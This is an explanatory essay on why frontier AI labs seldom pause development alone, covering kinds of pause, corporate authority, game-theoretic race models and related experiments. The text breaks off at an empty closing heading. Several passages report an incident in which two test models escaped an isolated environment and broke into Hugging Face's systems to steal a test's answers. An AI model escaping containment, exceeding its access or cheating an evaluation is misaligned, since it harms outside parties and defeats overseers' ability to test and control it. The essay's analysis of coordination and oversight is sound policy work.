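# Why AI Labs Rarely Pause Alone: Competition, Duties to Investors and Ways to Coordinate

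## What is a pause, and who at a lab can order one?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a pause is a developer's decision to hold back a model or to stop some of the work that makes models more capable. These developers are mostly frontier labs, the companies whose models are at or near the highest level of capability. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. People with real authority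 over the pace of AI therefore believe that it may have to slow, and that their own company cannot slow it alone. This is a collective-action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each has a reason not to.

A developer might want more time because nobody can yet make AI systems reliably behave as their makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment, and methods for monitoring and securing the systems are also incomplete. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong,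 if developers spent it on alignment.

The main frontier labs in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which absorbed his AI company xAI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the gap between the American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models is usually no longer than six to twelve months. A delay of a few weeks can therefore change a company's rank.

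### What a lab can stop

A "pause" can be any of several measures, which differ widely in what a lab gives up and which risks they reduce. The mildest is to delay a release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra, and that it would expand testing and security before releasing it (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did reach that level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with stronger safeguards. A delay like this addresses misuse by outsiders, such as criminals who would use the model to attack hospitals or banks. The lab loses some weeks of sales,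 and a rival may release its product first.

A lab can also restrict access, for example by offering the full model only to vetted customers. The lab keeps part of its revenue, and defenders such as security firms can use the model before attackers can. But the protection is only as good as the vetting. OpenAI split its GPT-5.6 model into restricted tiers in the summer of 2026, although Nolan reported that US officials had forced the change.

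Withdrawing a model that is already on sale is harder on a company, because customers have built their own products on it and may leave for a competitor. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, again under government pressure. Withdrawal is the natural response to a danger discovered only after release. However, it is useless once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because nobody can recall the copies.

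Delay, restriction and withdrawal are all forms of deployment pause, in which a lab decides to hold back or withdraw a model from users, though training may continue. The pause affects only external deployment, so the lab's own staff and automated research systems can go on using a model that the public has never seen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

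Withholding a model from the public does not prevent harm during internal testing, as an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows. During internal testing, two of its models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI later said that it had never intended to release the prototype. It responded by deactivating and encrypting the prototype and restricting researchers' access to it, which had no effect on customers.

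Internal use also matters because a lab can use an unreleased model to help design the next one, so capabilities can keep growing while the lab releases nothing new. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun a small experiment to guard against this. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. The wait is short, but unlike a release delay, it restricts how the company uses its own model.

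A training pause goes further, stopping some or all of the work that makes models more capable. A lab can halt either of the two main phases of training: pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, or reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Some of that cost is permanent, including new monitoring that OpenAI estimated consumes computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored work uses.

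Anthropic instead paused training. It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that Anthropic's current models stay on sale. Unlike a deployment pause, a training pause takes nothing from customers today, but it delays the company's next model. It also addresses dangers that a deployment pause misses, such as the theft of a powerful model or an escape during testing, because the more dangerous model does not yet exist.

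Even so, research continues during a training pause. Staff can still find better algorithms and test them at small scale, and the next large run may then produce a bigger jump in capability than the canceled one would have. Only a halt to all capability research would prevent this. No frontier lab has tried one, and it would hurt a company far more than a training pause, since the company would expect to lose customers and researchers to competitors that kept improving their models. The best-known public demand of this type covers only superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for prohibiting it until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* includes the text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,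 Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," in part because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

He supports pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Pacing addresses the general danger that models improve faster than anyone can test and secure them. It spreads the burden on a company over time, which makes it easier for the company to accept than a pause. It is also harder for outsiders to confirm, because a paced lab never visibly stops.

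People who endorse "pacing" can still disagree about whether AI should advance more slowly than it does today. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, calls the term vague and has proposed a more exact meaning. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A lab that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. Under this definition, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do now. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in his September essay that companies must improve their models more slowly.

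The vocabulary causes confusion even within a single text. In his second essay, Amodei rejects a pause in AI development but also announces that Anthropic had put off its next pretraining run. The two positions are consistent because the delay affected only one run at one company. Anthropic postponed it for some weeks, as a step toward pacing, and continued the rest of its research.

### Alone, on condition, or together

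In a unilateral pause, one lab stops regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's six-week pause and OpenAI's two-week pause were both unilateral, as neither company waited for anyone else. The lab that stops bears the whole competitive disadvantage.

A conditional pause starts or continues only if named rivals pause too. This protects a cautious lab from falling behind, but if every lab waits for the others, none of them will pause. Labs also need a way to check that their rivals have met the condition. Releases are fairly easy to monitor because product launches are public, but training takes place inside data centers, so a company could announce a halt and keep training. This is why Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who check whether a lab keeps to its safety commitments. He describes them as the key to making any promise about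 pacing verifiable.

In a coordinated pause, several labs stop together, by agreement or under a common rule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary one with his staff in September 2026, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, sets out how it could work in practice:

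1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. The developers analyze the dangerous capabilities and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The third step distinguishes the scheme from a series of unilateral pauses. A developer that finds and reports a danger does not then fall behind its rivals, so it has less reason to avoid looking. But in the simplest version of the proposal, participation is voluntary and depends only on public pressure, so each company is free to ignore the notice.

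### Who decides

Most frontier labs have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* correspond roughly to the two main kinds of pause. At the "High" level, OpenAI commits to not deploying a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

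OpenAI's framework is also unusually clear about who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the danger and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership, which is also responsible for the business, can approve or reject those recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

Employees below the executive level have some authority to stop work. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams on call. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. They can halt one job for a short time but cannot cancel a model, and executives can reorganize their teams. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still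 exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The chief executive, who ranks above the safety staff and runs the company from day to day, can normally delay a release or a training run. A pause long enough to threaten the company's finances would be a matter for the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. The directors oversee the company on behalf of the stockholders, who own it and usually elect them. They owe legal duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders.

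A stockholder with enough votes to choose the board is a controlling owner. Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling owner of Meta, so he could order a pause on his own, and Musk holds a similar position at SpaceX. The head of Google DeepMind answers to Google's management and ultimately to the board of its parent company, Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with extra votes. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected by what the company does.

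Not everyone thinks this chain should decide. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to leaving the pace of AI to an industry that polices itself. It notes that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Governments can already bypass the chain. Officials in Washington made the decision to hold back GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's suspended models. According to Nolan, they acted with few rules and little transparency.

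## Why does a lab that fears the risk keep going?

A chief executive who can order a pause and believes the technology is dangerous may still continue, because the result of a pause depends on what other labs do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how this can happen even when nobody is reckless.

### Two labs, two games

Suppose two equally matched labs must each choose whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will choose. Each outcome gives each lab a score that reflects everything the lab cares about, including profit and safety. If both pause, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If one pauses alone, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4.

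If the rival pauses, a lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, the lab gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for the lab either way. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives the two conditions that produce one: each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, and all do worse when everyone defects than when everyone cooperates. Fearing the risk doesn't change which choice is better for a lab, because the payoffs already include that risk.

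Now suppose the danger also threatens the winner. A lab that races alone may lose control of its own model, so its payoff falls from 4 to 2.

| The lab's choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, first game | 4 | 1 |
| Race, second game | 2 | 1 |

A lab now does better to pause if its rival pauses, but it still does better to race if its rival races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, since neither lab gains by changing course alone. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. A lab's best choice depends on the probability, p, that its rival will pause. Pausing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so pausing is better when p is above one half.

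The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab prefers to race even when it is certain that its rival will pause, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would be enough, as would a reward of more than 1 for pausing. In the assurance game, the payoffs can stay as they are, because each lab needs only good reason to believe that the other will stop, through either trust or verification. A promise to pause if the rival does makes sense in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma a lab would want to break that promise once its rival had stopped.

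Repetition can narrow the gap between the games. Suppose that two labs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and that each pauses until it catches the other racing, then races forever. A lab that cheats earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, while a lab that keeps pausing earns 3 each round. With these numbers, pausing earns at least as much on average if the chance of another round is at least one in three and labs detect cheating at once. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) warns that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played only once. A lab that gained a decisive lead by cheating would have little to fear from later retaliation.

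### Which game are the labs in?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because a lab that slows alone risks defeat. But that risk exists in both games. Both also fit Sam Altman's remark, quoted by Axios, that pacing is "in everyone's interest." The games differ in what a lab would do if it knew that its rivals had stopped.

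Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) addresses this question most directly. The company said it expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Those are the preferences of an assurance game. But the essay also describes the incentive to "defect quietly" as enormous, because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. That is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma. The company's statement is also weak evidence of its preferences by itself, since a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would benefit from persuading its rivals that it would pause.

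Researchers have studied the question mostly for states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is "strategically sound." *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model a race in which the game changes with how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, compared with the benefits of winning. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states race if they consider catastrophe only moderately bad, and both pause if they consider it extremely bad. Between these extremes, the model produces either an assurance game or an uneven situation in which the leader prefers to pause but the follower races in the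 hope of overtaking it. The pressure to race is greatest when the two are nearly level.

That last result is discouraging for the American labs, which are rarely more than a few months apart. On the other hand, Roussel and colleagues stress that players act on the danger they perceive, and specialists perceive a serious one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 16.6 percent chance that competitive dynamics in AI would cause a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These judgments have no track record behind them, and the people who run the labs may not share them.

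Two labs can also disagree about the payoffs. Suppose one lab expects a payoff of 2 from racing alone, while the other dismisses the danger and expects 4. The second will race whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will race too, despite its caution.

The problem remains even if every lab takes the danger seriously, provided that each believes itself the most careful. Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. Any lab could say the same about its competitors in the United States or China, although at most one can be right about being the most careful. A lab that believes its rivals are less careful has a reason to build the technology first, because it fears that pausing alone would hand the technology to them. It may therefore rate pausing alone at −2 instead of 0. In the assurance game, it should then pause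 only if it thinks its rival will do so with probability above three quarters. If it also trusts its own precautions enough to rate racing alone above 3, it is back in a prisoner's dilemma.

### A model of the race

So far each lab has had only two choices. In practice a lab can also keep going while spending less on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a well-known model of this choice at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It works as follows:

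1. Several teams, n in number, compete to build the first transformative AI. Chance gives each a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

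In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level, s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, an average loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(e × n), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because each is less likely to win and so bears less of the risk that its own cuts create. It also falls as enmity grows, because each team has more to lose by coming second.

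Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases with more information. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams compensate by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second. A large lead lets it be careful, while a close rival forces it to cut precautions. For μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

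| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but the other patterns have exceptions. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, as the last two rows show. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

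Frontier labs are closest to the last column, since public releases and test scores show roughly where each rival stands. This complicates any plan based on openness. Evidence that a rival is keeping its safety commitments builds the trust that an assurance game requires, but a lab has reason to cut corners if it also learns that the rival is about to catch up. Ideally, an embedded evaluator would report whether a lab is keeping its commitments without revealing how close it is to catching up.

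The model depends on the race having a single prize and a finish line. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that late entrants sometimes do better than the leader because they can build on its research. If coming first is worth little, labs gain little by cutting safety to get there.

### When labs might cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all writing from OpenAI, asked what would make cooperation rational. Their condition is the calculation in the two-lab example, written in general form. A lab should cooperate if

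p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where p is the probability that its rival cooperates, a is the payoff when both cooperate, b when the lab cooperates alone, c when it alone defects, and d when both defect. Each term corresponds to one of the five factors that Askell and colleagues expect to favor cooperation. In the list below, each comes with an example from AI, in most cases a hypothetical one.

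1. High trust means a higher p. If outside evaluators confirmed that a competitor had really stopped a training run, a lab would have more reason to stop its own.
2. Shared upside means a higher a. Labs that use a joint pause to solve alignment problems gain more than labs that merely wait. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests joint safety testing and pooled resources, which would make cooperation more productive.
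3. Low exposure means a higher b. If rivals refuse to follow, a lab that delays its next training run but keeps selling its existing models loses less than a lab that withdraws its products.
4. Low advantage means a lower c. If regulators refused to approve models trained during an agreed pause, a lab would gain little by training one in secret.
5. Shared downside means a lower d. An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in can persuade several labs at once that continuing to race is worse than they had thought.

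Small changes to the payoffs can matter. In the assurance game above, raising the payoff for pausing alone from 0 to 0.5 lowers the required probability from one half to one third. Lowering the payoff when both race from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect. A lab that visibly trusts its rival also gives the rival reason to trust it in return, while visible distrust encourages distrust. The prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve. Askell and colleagues point out that any adjustment that solves it would also solve a stag hunt, but only some of the adjustments that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

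### How people behave in a race

These models assume that decision-makers calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually choose. They recruited 471 participants online and analyzed the decisions of 338. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

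Speed put a player's own earnings at risk, because a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Participants chose Unsafe in about 58 percent of decisions: 64 percent in the 10 percent group, which had the lowest maximum risk, and 56 percent in each of the other two. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each in the 10 percent group, 27 in the middle-risk group and 7 in the highest-risk group. The 10 percent group therefore faced no dilemma, because constant racing was slightly better for both players. In the other two groups, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, even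 though two players who always did so could expect less than half of what they would earn by always choosing Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would act more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general taste for risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were roughly 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the logic of assurance, in which each side's restraint depends on the other's, but it is not conclusive, because the effect narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of regression they had planned in advance.

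The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and the effect was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment also never removed the competitor, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Participants played for a few pounds, risky choices endangered only the player who made them, and players could not negotiate a pause.

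Role-playing exercises allow players richer behavior but give researchers less control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports races emerging between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Language models are a poor substitute for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven models play a version of the race from the online experiment and found no common strategy. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the game's state.

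### Can a reputation for safety pay?

One objection to this argument is that caution may bring a lab business rather than put it at a disadvantage. Askell and colleagues explain that customers who prefer safe products and can recognize them will pay more for them and avoid companies with a record of failures. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years then has a commercial reason to be careful. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure make failures expensive.

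This argument applies less well to AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A catastrophe could also cost far more than any company could pay, so companies would give the risk too little weight.

The evidence that a reputation for safety helps a lab financially is only suggestive. When Anthropic called for a way to pause the whole industry in June 2026, it was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). Speaking openly about danger had evidently not ruined it. But nobody has shown how much of that value came from its reputation and how much from the quality of its models. Its engineers were also shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, so investors were backing a company that warned about speed while moving very fast. Its valuation is therefore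 weak evidence of how they would treat a company that stopped.

A business customer may value a pause before release for careful testing, because it reduces the risk of an embarrassing failure. But a pause in training offers that customer little immediate benefit and delays the next upgrade.

Even a reward for caution might not stop the race. Suppose reputation raises the payoff for pausing alone from 0 to 1.5. In the assurance game, a lab then does better by pausing whatever its rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab now does better by pausing if its rival races, but still does better by racing if its rival pauses. The stable result is that one lab pauses and earns the reputation while the other races and takes the lead, unless the other lab has its own reason to follow the first, in what supporters call a "race to the top."

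## How much would one lab's restraint achieve?

The effect of one lab's pause depends on how much danger it removes and on what the lab's rivals do in the meantime. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 produce different results, mainly because one ties the danger to the leading lab, while the other adds up the danger from every lab.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's readiness, rises at a fixed rate, g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when at least one firm is above the threshold. The hazard, or rate of disasters, then depends on how far the more capable firm is above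 it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops its own AI at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival does the same. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally.

The model compares two patterns of behavior, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, if both firms are at the threshold, they move at the same speed as the threshold, g, so they never cross it. If one firm is ahead in pacing, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait.

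Suppose the firms start level on the threshold, the hazard above it is a constant, λ, and both firms discount future profits at rate r. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk, so each unit of current profit is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but may end at any moment. The hazard then works like an extra discount rate, and each unit of current profit is worth

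1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. It equals 0.02 when α − β = 0.04 and g = 0.5. If these are annual rates, the firms gain more from pacing together than from racing together when the hazard from racing exceeds 2 percent a year.

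This test only compares two joint outcomes, and a firm might still want to abandon the better one. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also work out which patterns are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone. For a constant hazard they find:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium. No equilibrium in which firms respond only to the current state of the race keeps two level firms pacing forever.
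- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff matches the value test because each firm sees the other's progress immediately. If one firm stops pacing, its rival starts racing at once, so the first firm gains no lead and ends up with the value of racing. The upper cutoff applies to a firm that slows while its rival keeps racing. That firm gives up growth at the full rate α and gets no benefit from a slower rival, so it will slow only if the hazard is larger.

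Below the lower cutoff, the firms would rather race together than pace together, because they consider only their own lost profits and ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. This means they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Between the cutoffs, their position resembles the assurance game, since each would pace if it expected the other to.

If two firms are level and one races, the other achieves nothing by stopping, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. A leader's restraint, however, reduces the danger, at least for a time. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is exactly on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the rival is willing to pace, the leader slows down, the rival catches up, and both stay safe from then on. If the rival always races, the leader's slowdown only postpones the danger until the two are level.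 It also costs the leader about 1.5 percent of the value of its future profits, so a leader that cares only about profit will not slow down. A leader that gave even modest weight to the public's losses might accept this small cost.

If capabilities are already far above the threshold, safety takes so long to catch up that both firms prefer to race. Existing models also keep creating danger while safety catches up.

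### Progress that rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a lab keeps a new model to itself for a fixed lag, L, between developing it and deploying it. A firm can then race in secret for L. By the time its rival finds out and responds, the firm has a lasting lead of (1 − g)L. If the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is too short for this lead to be worth having.

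The table applies their formulas to two invented markets. In both, g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, but in the market with strong rivalry, profits depend much more on being ahead. The last row assumes a hazard of 3 percent a year and a discount rate of 10 percent.

| | Weak rivalry (α = 0.10, β = 0.06) | Strong rivalry (α = 0.50, β = 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard above which joint pacing is worth more | 2% a year | 2% a year |
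| Hazard above which racing is no longer an equilibrium | 5% a year | 25% a year |
| Longest lag at which pacing survives | 4.8 years | about 6 months |

Strong rivalry greatly widens the range of hazard levels at which two firms can remain stuck in a race that both would like to leave. It also makes secrecy more damaging. Once cheating can go undetected for more than six months, each firm has an incentive to cheat even though both would be better off pacing, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

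Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, knowing that a rival is close can make a lab cut precautions. The teams in that model choose once and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can respond when a rival accelerates, and the faster it can respond, the less the rival gains by accelerating.

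### Three labs and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much less one lab's restraint achieves than a rule for all labs. The model covers a "takeoff period," which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. Each uses another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

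In the baseline case, racing labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' combined value would cut the research share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 6 percent. Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up and makes every later model less dangerous.

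Racing labs go so much faster mainly because they are competing for the prize. If all three labs delay by a month, their chances of winning stay the same, but a lab that delays alone becomes less likely to win. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as would justify the delay under a common rule.

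Gan then holds one lab at a low research share and lets the other two respond:

| Research share under restraint | Rivals' share if only one lab holds back | Risk if only one lab holds back | Risk if all three hold back | One lab's part of the full reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A lab that almost ends its capability research alone therefore achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. A much milder rule reduces risk more if it covers every lab. Three labs at 10 percent face less risk than one lab at almost zero while its two rivals keep racing.

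Most of the benefit of one lab's restraint comes from that lab's own slowdown. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, Gan's formula would give a risk of about 61 percent. The risk falls further, to 57 percent, because the rivals slow down too. With one lab almost out of the race, each rival has about an even chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and slightly less to gain from extra speed. But if the prize is worth less than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up. In the baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount.

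If a lab stops while equally advanced rivals race on, it removes roughly its own share of the danger in Gan's model and none of it in Fudenberg and Koh's. Which model is closer to the truth depends on the type of danger. Any frontier lab could suffer an escape like the Hugging Face incident, so having one fewer lab run tests that risk an escape makes an accident less likely. But if a danger appears only when somebody first reaches a certain capability, the withdrawal of one of several close competitors will barely delay it.

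Gan's percentages depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that the prize makes up half of the industry's value and that racing labs spend 50 percent on research, then set the importance of arriving early so that labs in the model would choose that figure. The model therefore shows what would follow if labs raced this hard, but not whether they do. If arriving early mattered half as much, racing labs would spend 8 percent on research and the risk would be 49 percent.

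The calibration also fails under some plausible conditions. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, 50 percent is not a stable choice, whatever value is placed on arriving early. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so slowing down means spending longer in a more dangerous state. This limitation is serious because the AI Futures forecasts that Gan cites have medians from 9 to 18 months. The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, and the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that those surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and that assuming one should raise the estimates. Finally, if nobody learned anything from safety research, delay would only add exposure to the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

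### Would pausing alone help or hurt?

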